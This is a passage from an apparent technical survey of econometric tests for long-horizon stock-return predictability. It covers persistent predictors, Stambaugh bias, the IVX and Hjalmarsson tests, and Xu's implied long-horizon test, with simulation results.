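| Global activity | 60 | 16.3% (0.0042) | 56.4% (0.0161) | 63.0% (0.0192) |
| Oil price | 1 | 77.4% (0.043) | 87.3% (0.286) | 87.3% (0.286) |
| Oil price | 12 | 23.7% (0.123) | 74.0% (0.650) | 74.9% (0.661) |
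| Oil price | 24 | 16.9% (0.156) | 65.9% (0.801) | 69.1% (0.845) |
| Oil price | 60 | 12.7% (0.198) | 69.1% (0.970) | 76.3% (1.071) |

*Share of 90 percent confidence intervals that contain the true response in Xu's simulations, with the median length of the interval in brackets*

The extra lag hardly matters for oil production, which has almost no memory, but it matters a great deal for the two persistent series. At 12 months, the robust interval for the oil price's response to its own shock contains the true response in 24 percent of samples without the extra lag and in 74 percent with it. Adding the lag also makes the interval more than five times as long. Xu notes that Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller found similar behaviour in simulations of a single AR(1).

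The simulated shocks come from a GARCH model with normal innovations and no asymmetry, so both formulas are valid in large samples once the regression has the extra lag. The gaps between the last two columns therefore reflect the limited sample size. The experiment doesn't measure how much Xu's formula helps when the scores are correlated.

Even with the extra lag, coverage for the persistent series falls well short of 90 percent at long horizons. Xu attributes this mainly to bias in the estimated responses, which no standard error can correct. He uses a bootstrap that estimates the bias from simulated samples and subtracts it. The critical values also come from the simulations. For the response to the oil price's own shock, the bootstrap raises the coverage of the augmented robust interval from 74.0 to 90.0 percent at 12 months and increases its median length from 0.65 to 0.83. At 60 months,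 coverage rises from 69.1 to 87.5 percent. Coverage for the response to global activity at that horizon improves less, from 56.4 to 74.3 percent.

Using too many lags can reduce coverage. When Xu used 12 lags instead of two, the robust interval's coverage for a production shock at 60 months fell from 89.2 to 77.0 percent, while coverage with his formula fell only from 87.5 to 86.6 percent. In a second experiment, where the true model had two lags, the extra lag mattered much less. At 12 months, it raised the robust interval's coverage for the oil price's own shock from 63.9 to 72.7 percent.

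### What the extra lag costs

A persistent variable moves widely over a long sample, and this variation makes the estimate of its slope more precise. The extra lag removes most of this variation and leaves only the one-step shocks. In the AR(1), the large-sample variance of the estimated one-step slope rises from (1 − rho²)/n to 1/n. With 240 observations and rho = 0.95, the standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.065.

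At longer horizons the cost can turn into a gain. Take the working model with no predictability and constant error variance, where the outcome is the sum of the next h returns. With x(t−1) as a control, the tested regressor is the predictor's own shock v(t), whose variance is (1 − rho²) Var[x]. The scores are uncorrelated, so

Var[estimated slope] ≈ sigma² / (n Var[x]) × h / (1 − rho²)

The last fraction takes the place of the longer factor in the previous section.

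| h | rho | Factor without the extra lag | Factor with the extra lag | Ratio of standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 10.3 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8.25 | 5.33 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 15.0 | 41.0 | 1.65 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 32.0 | 16 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 118.7 | 123 | 1.02 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 176 | 80 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 1,615 | 615 | 0.62 |

*Large-sample values for the slope of the sum of the next h values, under the null and with constant variance; a ratio above one means that the extra lag makes the estimate less precise*

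With a persistent predictor, adding the extra lag greatly reduces power at one step but has almost no effect on it at 12. At longer horizons without the lag, successive regressors are nearly the same and multiply nearly the same sums of errors, so additional dates add little information. With the lag, the test relies on the predictor's shocks, which are smaller but new at each date. At one step there is no overlap, so the lag reduces power without improving the standard errors. Any benefit at that horizon has to come from protection against the effects of persistence, the subject of the next section.

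### Very long horizons with a unit root

The method also covers series with a unit root, provided the horizon is short relative to the sample. In their *Corrigendum* (2022), Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller reported that one of their technical assumptions, as printed, excluded several nonstationary models with more than one lag, and they proposed a replacement.

Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller also point out that the result fails if the series has a unit root and h is a fixed share of the sample. Let y(t) = y(t−1) + u(t), so the true slope is one at every horizon. The h-step error is the sum of h one-step errors, and only n − h dates have an observed outcome, so the variance of the augmented slope is roughly h/(n − h). The standard deviation is 0.58 both with 240 observations and a horizon of 60 and with 2,400 observations and a horizon of 600, so having more data does not make the estimate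 more precise if the horizon grows in proportion.

The estimate is not approximately normal either. In the regrouped sum, each error is multiplied by the sum of the h errors before it. The average square of these sums is close to its expected value only if the sample contains many separate stretches of length h, and here it contains four. If rho is below one, the influence of old shocks dies out, the variance of the h-step error stops growing, and the problem disappears.

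### What a predictability test gains

Unlike Hodrick's standard error 1B, a regrouped formula can give a valid confidence interval if it keeps the predictor's shocks in the error. For the sum of two returns, the working model gives

y(t+1) + y(t+2) = 2 mu + beta (1 + rho) x(t) + [u(t+1) + beta v(t+1) + u(t+2)]

With x(t−1) as a control, the score is v(t) times the square bracket. Collecting the terms by date gives

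v(t−1)[u(t) + beta v(t)] + v(t−2)u(t)

which has an expected value of zero given the past whatever beta is. A researcher can therefore ask whether the long-horizon slope is 0.1 or 0.4 as well as whether it is zero.

Xu's formula may be preferable for stock returns, because the robust formula requires that the product of two past shocks to the predictor does not help predict the size of later return errors. Shocks to the dividend-price ratio are largely price changes with the sign reversed. If a fall in prices raises later volatility more than a rise does, the condition is likely to fail, as it did in the calculation with c.

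However, Xu's formula needs controls rich enough to recover the one-step errors. In the previous section, the omitted predictor z made a 12-month test based on 1B reject a true null for x about 10 percent of the time. With x(t−1) in the regression, the robust formula is correct, because x's shocks are independent of each other and of z. A test that uses Xu's formula with a one-step model containing only x rejects about 7 percent of the time, because z makes û(t) predictable. Past returns contain some information about z, so adding enough of them to the model leaves one-step errors that the history of x and y cannot predict linearly.

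Those additional controls may make the estimate less precise. If today's return is among them, the tested regressor is the part of the predictor's shock that the return does not explain. If the return explains 80 percent of the shock's variance, only 20 percent remains, and the standard error is 2.2 times as large.

The controls also affect what the test can detect. If x(t−1) helps to predict y(t+1) but x(t) does not, x is a useful predictor even though the one-step slope on x(t) is zero. To test whether the whole history of x is useless, a researcher must include the slopes on its earlier values in the null, as Dufour and colleagues did.

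## What goes wrong when the predictor is persistent?

If a predictor is highly persistent and its shocks are correlated with the errors in the outcome, the usual t-statistic is not normally distributed, even at one step and even when all the errors are martingale differences. The dividend-price ratio has both properties when the outcome is the stock return. *Taking Stock of Long-Horizon Predictability Tests* (Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis, 2022) reports simulations in which, under these two conditions, tests with an intended size of 5 percent rejected a true null about 30 percent of the time.

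### Why the t-statistic stops being normal

The central limit theorem for martingale differences requires stationary terms. If rho is one, the predictor is a random walk. The score x(t−1)u(t) is still a martingale difference, but its variance grows with t, so the theorem no longer applies.

An extreme case shows what can happen instead. Let u(t) = −v(t), where v(t) is i.i.d. with variance one, let x start at zero, and leave the constant out of the regression. Squaring x(t) = x(t−1) + v(t) and adding up over all dates gives

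sum of x(t−1)v(t) = [x(n)² − sum of v(t)²] / 2

In a large sample, x(n)/√n is a standard normal variable Z and the average of v(t)² is one, so the sum of the scores x(t−1)u(t), divided by n, behaves like (1 − Z²)/2. This variable has mean zero but is far from normal, because it never exceeds one half and has a long negative tail. It is positive whenever Z lies between −1 and 1, so the estimated slope is too high in 68 percent of samples.

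Persistence alone does not distort the t-test at one step. If the predictor's shocks are independent of the errors, and the errors are i.i.d. and normal, then the sum of the scores, given the whole path of x, is normal with variance sigma² times the sum of x(t−1)². The t-statistic divides this sum by an estimate of its standard deviation, so it is close to standard normal whatever the path. Correlation between the shocks and the errors also does little harm alone. If rho is well below one, old shocks die out, the average of x² converges to a constant, and the central limit theorem applies.

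Whether rho is close enough to one to cause trouble depends on the sample size, n. Theorists therefore write rho = 1 + c/n and hold c fixed as n grows, an approach called near-unit-root or local-to-unity asymptotics. This mathematical device keeps the predictor persistent relative to the sample, whereas a fixed rho below one would lead back to the normal distribution. A rho of 0.98 over 300 months and a rho of 0.995 over 1,200 months both give c = −6 and cause about the same trouble. However large the sample, c cannot be estimated precisely, because the error in the estimated rho shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, as c/n does.

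### Stambaugh's bias in the one-step slope

Split the outcome error into a part that moves with the predictor's shock and a remainder:

u(t) = g v(t) + e(t), with g = Cov[u(t), v(t)] / Var[v(t)]

Least squares estimates beta and rho with the same regressor, x(t−1). The two sampling errors are therefore linked:

estimated beta − beta = g (estimated rho − rho) + [sampling error due to e]

If e has mean zero given the predictor's shocks at every date, past and future, the last term averages to zero and the bias in beta is g times the bias in rho. This condition holds when the two shocks are jointly normal and i.i.d., but it can fail when they are only martingale differences.

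The estimate of rho is too low on average for two reasons. Least squares measures x from its sample average, which contains later shocks. A positive v(t) raises that average and so lowers x(t−1) relative to it, which creates a negative link between regressor and shock. This contributes about −(1 + rho)/n. In addition, samples in which the shocks happen to reinforce the predictor's movements also have a larger sum of squares in the denominator, so overestimates shrink more than underestimates. This contributes −2 rho/n. The total is −(1 + 3 rho)/n, and hence

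bias of estimated beta ≈ −g (1 + 3 rho) / n

Robert Stambaugh published this formula in 1999.

Suppose that rho = 0.98, the shocks u and v have a correlation of −0.9 and the same standard deviation, so g = −0.9, and there are 300 months of data. Equal standard deviations are realistic for the log dividend-price ratio. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, estimate them at 0.042 and 0.043 in US data from 1947 to 2009. On average, the estimate of rho is then too low by 3.94/300, or 0.013, and the estimate of beta is too high by 0.9 times that, or 0.012. The standard error of beta is √((1 − rho²)/n), which is 0.0115. So the estimated slope on a useless predictor is, on average, about one standard error above zero.

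More data do not help if the predictor is correspondingly more persistent. With 1,200 months and a rho of 0.995, the bias is again about one standard error.

### The bias at longer horizons

Boudoukh and colleagues derived the corresponding bias for a regression of the sum of the next h returns on x(t). When nothing predicts returns and the regression uses every month, it is

−(g/n) [h (1 + rho) + 2 rho (1 − rho^h) / (1 − rho)]

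The paper's introduction prints this formula without the minus sign, but the later proposition and its proof include it. If the researcher keeps only every h-th month, the bias is

−(g/n) h (1 + rho)(1 + 3 rho^h) / (1 + rho^h)

At h = 1 both reduce to Stambaugh's formula.

| Horizon in months | Bias with overlapping data | Bias with non-overlapping data | Standard error with overlapping data |
|---|---|---|---|
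| 1 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 12 | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| 36 | 0.366 | 0.353 | 0.369 |
| 60 | 0.563 | 0.520 | 0.574 |

*Approximate values for rho = 0.98, g = −0.9 and 300 months when returns are unpredictable; the standard error is the correct large-sample value under the null*

The bias and the sampling error both grow almost in proportion to the horizon, and the bias with overlapping observations stays close to one standard error in every row. A five-year slope of 0.5 can look economically important even though a useless predictor gives a larger estimate on average.

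The regression with overlapping data is more biased than the one with non-overlapping data, even though it has more observations. The effect of the sample average contributes h(1 + rho) to the bias in both, because it depends on the number of years covered and not on how often the researcher samples them. The difference comes from the link between the shocks and the predictor's sum of squares. With overlapping data, the sum of squares includes the months immediately after a shock, when its effect on x is still strong. Part of that effect has faded by the next recorded value in non-overlapping data, which can come up to h months later.

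In theory, the bias is at most about 20 percent larger with overlapping observations than with non-overlapping ones. In simulations with 300 months, a rho of 0.95 and a five-year horizon, it was 29 percent larger. This is not a strong reason to discard data when the predictor is only moderately persistent, because the non-overlapping estimates then vary more. With a rho of 0.99, however, Boudoukh and colleagues found little difference in spread between the two kinds of estimate, so overlapping observations bring little benefit to offset the extra bias.

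Hodrick's regression of one-month returns on the sum of the latest h predictor values is more biased than either. At a five-year horizon, its bias, rescaled for comparison, is 25 percent larger than the overlapping regression's when rho is 0.99 and twice as large when rho is 0.90. The regression divides by the estimated variance of the summed predictor, and that estimate is too low.

The problem remains when the predictor uses an older price. The dividend yield divides dividends by the price a year earlier, so its shocks are almost uncorrelated with returns in the same month. But they are correlated with returns twelve months earlier, which are also in the sample. In US data from 1968 to 2017, the estimated 12-month slope on the dividend yield is 0.069. Correcting for the same-month correlation lowers it only to 0.064, while correcting for the delayed correlation lowers it to −0.028.

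For the dividend-price ratio over the same period, correcting the bias changes the 12-month slope from 0.074 to −0.004 and the five-year slope from 0.354 to −0.034. These corrections assume that returns are unpredictable. In the simulations with 600 months, the five-year bias was 18 to 36 percent smaller when the predictor explained 0.5 percent of the variance of monthly returns than when it explained none. If the dividend-price ratio does predict returns, the adjusted slopes are therefore somewhat too low. Subtracting an average bias is also not enough for a valid test, because it leaves the shape of the t-statistic's distribution unchanged.

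### Dividing by the square root of h

In *Inference in Long-Horizon Regressions*, Hjalmarsson starts with a predictor whose shocks are uncorrelated with the outcome errors. If the predictor has a near-unit root, the overlap makes the ordinary t-statistic about √h times too large, as shown earlier. Hjalmarsson proves that dividing it by √h gives a standard normal statistic in the limit if the horizon grows more slowly than the sample, so the researcher doesn't need a HAC standard error.

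If the shocks are correlated, their common part must also be removed. Hjalmarsson does this by adding v(t+1) + … + v(t+h), the predictor's shocks over the forecast period, as a second regressor. The remaining error is then unrelated to the predictor's shocks, and the scaled t-statistic is again normal.

This would be easy if we knew rho, since v(t) = x(t) − rho x(t−1). At one step, the adjusted slope works out as

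estimated beta − g (estimated rho − rho)

Plugging in the estimated rho brings back the original biased slope. In the worked example, raising the assumed rho by 0.01 lowers the adjusted slope by 0.009, while its standard error is only 0.005. A small mistake about persistence can therefore decide the outcome, which is why Hjalmarsson uses a range of values for rho:

1. Estimate the two one-step equations and the correlation between their residuals.
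2. Run a unit-root test on the predictor and convert the result into a confidence interval for c, using published tables that depend on this correlation.
3. Run the regression with the added shocks for each value of c in the interval, and record the t-statistic.
4. To test for a positive slope, divide the smallest of these t-statistics by √h and compare it with 1.645.

The test rejects only if it would reject at every value of the persistence parameter c in a confidence interval. By Bonferroni's inequality, its size is at most the probability that the interval misses the true c plus the size of the test when c is known. The tables use narrower intervals to bring the overall size closer to the intended level.

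The method tests whether the h-step slope is zero. It assumes that u and v are martingale differences relative to their joint past, with finite fourth moments and constant unconditional variances and covariance. Their variances given the past may change. The predictor must be close to a unit root, because with less persistent predictors √h is too large a divisor and the test loses power.

### Building a less persistent instrument

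The IVX method, which Peter Phillips and Tassos Magdalinos introduced in 2009, does not require the researcher to know how persistent the predictor is. An instrument is a variable that takes the regressor's place in the scores. IVX builds one from the predictor's own changes:

z(t) = phi z(t−1) + [x(t) − x(t−1)], with z(0) = 0 and phi slightly below one

If x is a random walk, its changes are the shocks v(t), so z is an AR(1) in which old shocks fade. If x is much less persistent than phi, z stays close to x, apart from its starting value. For one-step forecasts, the estimated slope is the sum of z(t−1)y(t) divided by the sum of z(t−1)x(t−1), with y and x measured from their averages. The scores z(t−1)u(t) are martingale differences whose average square converges, and the test statistic has a standard distribution in large samples.

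Adding a lag, as in the previous section, also leaves a regressor without long memory, but IVX keeps more of the predictor's variation. Kostakis and colleagues set phi to 1 − 1/n^0.95. With 1,000 observations this is 0.9986, so half of a shock is still present after about 490 periods. The instrument is only slightly less persistent than a random walk, so the large-sample argument may not seem very reassuring. They used simulations to choose the largest exponent that kept the rejection rate near 5 percent in the hardest case, and adjusted the variance formula to account for estimating a constant.

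For a long horizon, they use the fact that the sum of the next h outcomes is

h mu + beta [x(t) + … + x(t+h−1)] + [u(t+1) + … + u(t+h)]

They multiply the h-period outcome by z(t), sum over all dates, and divide by the corresponding sum of z(t) times the first bracket. The result estimates beta, so the test is of the one-step slope even though the outcome is an h-period return. To find the estimate's variance, they regroup the scores by one-step error, as Hodrick did, so that each error is multiplied by the sum of h instrument values.

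Ordinary long-horizon tests reject a true null too often because of the overlap and the correlated shocks. Kostakis and colleagues attribute the excess rejections to the least-squares slope approaching about h times beta instead of beta, but that cannot explain them, since beta is zero under the null and h times zero is still zero.

The theory assumes that the outcome errors are martingale differences whose variance given the past is either constant or follows a stationary GARCH model with finite fourth moments. The predictor's shocks may be autocorrelated. The test needs an additional correction for changing variance only when the predictor is stationary, the errors follow a GARCH model and the horizon is fixed. The method can handle several predictors and test each one separately.

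Demetrescu, Rodrigues and Taylor (2022), in *Transformed regression-based long-horizon predictability tests*, test the long-horizon slope instead. They start from the transformed regression of Britten-Jones and colleagues, which multiplies one-period returns by totals of predictor values, but form the totals from z instead of x:

estimated long-horizon slope = sum of Z(t) y(t+1) / sum of z(t) x(t)

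where Z(t) is the total of the latest h values of z, with fewer terms at the ends of the sample. They use standard errors that allow for changing variance.

Their preferred version also removes the part of each return that moves with the predictor's shock. They fit an autoregression to the predictor, regress returns on its residuals, and subtract the fitted part from the returns before estimating the slope. This would fail with ordinary least squares, for the same reason that Hjalmarsson needs a range of values for rho. With the IVX instrument, the error from estimating the autoregression becomes negligible in large samples if the predictor is persistent. If it is not, an extra term in the standard error accounts for that error.

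The errors must again be martingale differences, but their variance may change in almost any way. It can shift permanently during the sample and respond more to negative shocks than to positive ones. This flexibility requires the predictor to follow an autoregression with a finite number of lags and the coefficient that links the two shocks to stay constant.

### How often the tests reject a true null

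Kostakis and colleagues compared the tests on 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations.

| Correlation of shocks | rho | h | Ordinary t divided by √h | Newey–West | Hodrick (1B) | Hjalmarsson | IVX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | 1 | 1 | 30.6% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| −0.99 | 1 | 50 | 34.1% | 59.5% | 31.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| −0.99 | 0.995 | 1 | 11.9% | 12.1% | 11.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
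| −0.99 | 0.995 | 50 | 11.8% | 33.4% | 13.2% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| −0.99 | 0.95 | 1 | 5.6% | 5.7% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| −0.99 | 0.95 | 50 | 0.7% | 18.7% | 6.4% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 5.2% | 18.2% | 6.4% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 50 | 0.6% | 13.8% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

*How often two-sided tests with an intended size of 5 percent rejected a true null*

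When the shocks are uncorrelated, only the Newey–West test rejects far too often, and only at the long horizon. When the shocks are almost perfectly correlated and rho is one, the rejection rate with Hodrick's 1B standard error barely changes with the horizon but is about 30 percent. Ang and Bekaert's finding that 1B rejects close to 5 percent of the time therefore depends on the predictor they simulated. The Hjalmarsson and IVX tests are the only ones that never reject much more than 5 percent of the time, though Hjalmarsson's rejects too rarely when rho is 0.95. The results with GARCH errors are similar.

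The simulations by Demetrescu and colleagues are more demanding, because they use shorter samples and look at each tail separately. With 250 observations, a unit root, a correlation of −0.95 and a horizon of 20, their test for a positive slope rejects 5.9 percent of the time and Hjalmarsson's rejects 3.3 percent. An IVX version of Hodrick's summed-predictor regression, which Phillips and Lee proposed in 2013, rejects 10.5 percent of the time. The test of Demetrescu and colleagues for a negative slope hardly ever rejects here. A two-sided rejection rate near 5 percent can therefore result from too many rejections in one tail and too few in the other.

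Hjalmarsson's test can also reject too often if its model of the predictor is wrong. When rho was 0.92 and the predictor's shocks had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the test for a negative slope at a horizon of five rejected a true null 35.5 percent of the time. Demetrescu and colleagues' test is designed for autocorrelated shocks, and its rejection rates changed very little.

### Are factor returns predictable?

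Kostakis and colleagues applied the IVX test to nine US stock-return series, which all end in 2016 or 2017 and in some cases begin in 1927. One series is the market return minus the risk-free rate. The others are factor returns, the differences in return between groups of stocks, such as small and large companies or past winners and losers. To avoid searching for predictors that worked, they used six standard ones: three valuation ratios, the Treasury bill rate, the gap between long and short interest rates, and the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds.

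The dividend-price ratio appears to predict market returns strongly at long horizons when tested with Newey–West or Hansen–Hodrick standard errors, but it is not significant at any horizon under the IVX test. The earnings-price ratio, the book-to-market ratio and both interest-rate variables do predict monthly market returns, but the evidence generally weakens as the horizon grows. With annual returns, none of the six predictors is significant for the market at any horizon.

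Results for the other factors vary widely. The corporate yield gap predicts the returns of past winners over past losers at all the monthly horizons tested. Three of the six predictors are significant for one measure of the return of profitable over unprofitable companies, but none is significant for a second measure, which is built differently. Across the 54 pairs of nine series and six predictors, we would expect about three rejections by chance at one month. There are more than a dozen, which suggests that some short-run predictability is real.

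Kostakis and colleagues conclude that long-horizon regressions add little and that researchers should test the one-step model directly. Part of the weakening in the evidence of predictability at longer horizons could reflect lower power, since the IVX test's power falls with the horizon in their simulations. The long-horizon results therefore do not show that returns are unpredictable over several years.

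### One-step tests that relax the error assumptions

All these methods require outcome errors that the past cannot predict. Pitarakis proposes a randomized test of the one-step slope that drops this requirement. The researcher estimates the model with and without the predictor, then tosses a biased coin for each date to split the squared residuals from the model without the predictor into two groups. The test compares the simple average of the two group means with the mean squared residual from the model with the predictor. The difference, divided by its standard error and squared, has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

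Under the null, the statistic depends mainly on terms of the form

(w(t) − 1)(u(t)² − sigma²)

where the weight w(t) comes from the coin and has mean one. Because the tosses are independent of the data, these terms are martingale differences even if the errors are serially correlated. The usual gain in fit from a useless predictor shrinks like 1/n, whereas the noise from the coin shrinks only like 1/√n. In a large sample the noise dominates, and the predictor's persistence no longer matters.

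The same noise can hide a weak but real effect. A coin closer to fair adds less noise, but an exactly fair coin is ruled out because it would make the weights constant in the limit. Two researchers with the same data could also reach different conclusions because their coin tosses differed. Pitarakis reduces the dependence on one set of tosses by adding up the statistics from many sets.

The test still needs a consistent estimate of the slope, so it does not cover the earlier case in which a stationary predictor's shocks are correlated with serially correlated errors.

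Tests based on the Cauchy estimator, which replace the predictor in the score with its sign, deal with heavy tails and persistent volatility. If the outcome has a known mean of zero under the null, the score is u(t) when x(t−1) is positive and −u(t) when it is negative, so it is a martingale difference if u(t) is. Its square is always u(t)², so neither the predictor's persistence nor an extreme value of x can affect the variance of the sum. If volatility moves very slowly, the average of u(t)² may not converge, but the researcher can first divide each outcome by an estimate of its current volatility. These tests ignore the predictor's size, so a dividend-price ratio slightly above its usual level counts as much as a record high.

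## Can the h-step test be built from the one-step model, and do longer horizons add evidence?

A researcher can compute the h-step slope from two one-step regressions and test whether it is zero without running a long-horizon regression. If the one-step model is right, this test is more precise than a direct one. But with a single predictor, it uses almost the same evidence as an ordinary one-step test, so a significant result at five years is seldom independent support for a result at one year.

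### From two short regressions to a long-horizon slope

The implied estimate of the long-horizon slope is beta (1 − rho^h) / (1 − rho), evaluated at the least-squares estimates of beta and rho.

John Campbell and Robert Shiller used the idea in 1988, and Hodrick developed it in 1992 for a VAR of stock returns, the dividend yield and the Treasury bill rate relative to its average over the previous year. A fitted VAR determines the covariance between any two of its series at any lag. Hodrick sums the covariances between the dividend yield and the returns one to h months later, then divides by the variance of the dividend yield. In US data from 1952 to 1987, the monthly VAR, estimated without four-year returns, implies that the dividend yield explains 1 percent of the variation in returns at one month and 37 percent at four years.

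In *Testing for Multiple-Horizon Predictability*, Xu drops lagged returns from the system, which leaves the two equations of the working model. The standard error comes from the delta method, which approximates a nonlinear function of the estimates by a straight line. Let

S = 1 + rho + … + rho^(h−1) = (1 − rho^h) / (1 − rho)

D = beta [1 + 2 rho + 3 rho² + … + (h−1) rho^(h−2)]

A small change in beta changes the long-horizon slope S times as much, and a small change in rho changes it D times as much. Hence

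estimated slope − true slope ≈ S (estimated beta − beta) + D (estimated rho − rho)

The two regressions have the same regressor, x(t−1). If the errors are martingale differences with constant variance given the past, the variance of the implied slope in a large sample is therefore

[S² Var[u] + 2 S D Cov[u, v] + D² Var[v]] / (n Var[x])

### How precise is the implied estimate?

Under the null, beta is zero, so D is also zero and the variance reduces to its first term, sigma² / (n Var[x]) times S². At rho = 0.5 and h = 4, S is 1.875 and S² is about 3.5. The corresponding factor for the direct regression is 8.25, from the formula in the section on overlap. The square-root-of-h test uses the direct slope, but its standard error is based on a factor of h², which is 16 here.

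| h | rho | Implied slope | Direct slope | Assumed by the square-root-of-h test | Rejection rate of that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 8.25 | 16 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 16 | 4.3% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 32.0 | 144 | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 0.95 | 84.5 | 118.7 | 144 | 3.1% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 176 | 3,600 | under 0.01% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 364 | 1,615 | 3,600 | 0.3% |

*Large-sample variance factors under the null with constant variance, and how often the square-root-of-h test rejects a true null when its intended size is 5 percent and the two shocks are uncorrelated*

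For any rho between 0 and 1, the implied factor is at most the direct factor, which is at most h². Each can be written as a sum over all pairs of whole numbers i and k from 0 to h − 1. The terms are rho^(i+k) for the implied factor, rho^|i−k| for the direct factor, and 1 for h². Since |i − k| is never larger than i + k, rho^(i+k) ≤ rho^|i−k| ≤ 1 for every pair. The three factors are equal only if h = 1 or rho = 1.

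The extra variance of the direct slope comes from past values of the predictor. When its terms are grouped by one-step error, the direct score multiplies each error u(t+1) by the sum x(t) + x(t−1) + … + x(t−h+1). The best linear prediction of that sum from x(t) is S x(t), and the implied score uses only this prediction. The remainder is uncorrelated with x(t), so in the working model it adds noise but no information about beta. The argument also holds for negative rho, where the implied factor is again below the direct one.

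### When the square-root-of-h statistic shrinks to zero

The last column of the table shows the problem that led Xu to propose the implied test. Hjalmarsson's divisor, √h, is too large unless the predictor is close to a random walk over the whole horizon. If h(1 − rho) grows without limit, the statistic converges to zero under the null.

For a fixed rho below one, we can find the rate from the direct factor, which is close to h(1 + rho)/(1 − rho) at long horizons. Dividing by h² gives the variance of the statistic, and multiplying by h gives a constant:

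variance of √h times the statistic → (1 + rho) / (1 − rho)

Xu's theorem for this case has 3 − rho in the numerator instead, which must be a slip. If rho is zero, the scores are uncorrelated and the ordinary t-statistic has a variance of one. Dividing the statistic by √h then gives a variance of 1/h, so the constant should be 1, but the printed expression gives 3. A lemma in the same paper also implies 1 + rho. The two expressions are nearly equal when rho is close to one, and the statistic shrinks at the same rate with either.

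The shrinkage reduces power. When beta is not zero, the long-horizon slope levels off at beta/(1 − rho), while the standard error of the square-root-of-h test keeps growing in proportion to h/√n. If the horizon grows faster than √n, the statistic goes to zero even though the predictor works. A researcher would find significance at the first few horizons and lose it at longer ones, whether or not the series is predictable in the long run.

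The implied statistic does not fade in this way, and Xu proves that it grows faster than the scaled one when the null is false and h(1 − rho) grows without limit. If the predictor is persistent enough that h(1 − rho) goes to zero, both statistics grow at the same rate, but the implied one is about 15 percent larger for a predictor outside the near-unit-root case. The difference again comes from the standard error, because the scaled test uses a variance a third larger than the true one when the null is false. These results assume that the horizon grows with the sample, but more slowly, and that the variance given the past is constant. Xu relaxes the second assumption for persistent predictors and recommends robust standard errors for stationary ones.

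### Why the implied test needs a bootstrap

If a researcher imposed the null on the standard error by setting D to zero, S would cancel and the implied t-statistic would equal the one-step t-statistic at every horizon. Xu instead computes D from the estimated beta, so the two statistics differ, and the covariance between the shocks determines how they differ.

In the earlier example, there are 300 months, rho is 0.98, and the shocks have equal standard deviations and a correlation of −0.9. If rho is estimated correctly and the estimated beta is 1.645 standard errors above zero, the five-year implied t-statistic is 2.64. If the estimated beta is instead 1.645 standard errors below zero, the statistic is only −1.16. The two differ in size because a positive estimate makes the covariance term negative and lowers the five-year standard error, while a negative estimate raises it. In theory, this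 asymmetry disappears as h/n goes to zero, but here h/n is 60/300, or one fifth.

Hodrick's results support the same conclusion. His four-year slope is 212 with a delta-method standard error of 33, a ratio of 6.4. When he simulated data in which returns were unpredictable, the standard deviation of that slope was 63. The estimate still lies beyond the 99th percentile of the simulated slopes, but comparing 6.4 with 1.96 would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

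Xu therefore takes the critical values from a bootstrap. The researcher first estimates the two equations and raises the estimate of rho by (1 + 3 rho)/(n − 1) to offset its downward bias. Then, for each date, the researcher draws a standard normal number and multiplies both residuals by it, which preserves the correlation between the shocks and any changes in their variance. The researcher feeds these new shocks through the equations to produce an artificial sample and recomputes the t-statistic, centered on the original slope estimate instead of zero. The 95th percentile of the t-statistics from 1,000 repetitions is the critical value for a one-sided 5 percent test.

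Without the bias correction, the artificial predictor is less persistent than the real one. Xu found that the uncorrected test rejects a true null too often when the predictor is persistent and its shocks are strongly negatively correlated with returns. The correction reduces this problem but, in theory, does not remove it when rho is within order 1/n of one.

### Size and power in simulations

Xu simulated 5,000 samples from each of four models, each fitted to US stock returns and a different predictor. The hardest case for size is the model based on the yearly dividend-price ratio, with 92 observations, rho = 0.898 and a shock correlation of −0.85. At horizons of one to five years, one-sided tests with an intended size of 5 percent rejected a true null 16 to 30 percent of the time with Newey–West standard errors and 15 to 19 percent with Hodrick's 1B. The implied test rejected 7.2 to 8.5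 percent of the time and the IVX test of Kostakis and colleagues 8.3 to 9 percent. In the other three models, both of these tests rejected close to 5 percent of the time.

When the true beta in the yearly model was 0.08, the implied test detected it in 51 to 57 percent of samples and Hjalmarsson's test in 22 to 28 percent. Part of that gap arises because the implied test rejects a true null slightly too often and Hjalmarsson's test rejects it too rarely. The IVX test had about the same power as the implied test here.

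The IVX test falls behind at long horizons in a model with 504 months and rho = 0.96:

| True beta | Horizon in months | Implied test | IVX test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.002 | 1 | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| −0.002 | 48 | 27.1% | 10.9% |
| −0.005 | 1 | 74.9% | 72.4% |
| −0.005 | 48 | 78.1% | 32.9% |
| −0.005, predictor's shocks autocorrelated | 1 | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| −0.005, predictor's shocks autocorrelated | 48 | 70.0% | 25.4% |

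*How often one-sided 5 percent tests detected a predictor modelled on the short interest index*

The power of the implied test hardly changes between one month and 48, as expected, since it uses the same two regressions at every horizon. It has more power than the IVX test at 48 months because it avoids the loss of power that comes from testing on long-horizon returns. Running the IVX test at one month would give nearly as much power.

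In the last two rows, the predictor's shocks have a small autocorrelation of −0.157, estimated from the real series. The implied test does not account for this autocorrelation, but its size remained accurate. The experiment provides little evidence about larger departures from the model.

### Which variables predict the equity premium?

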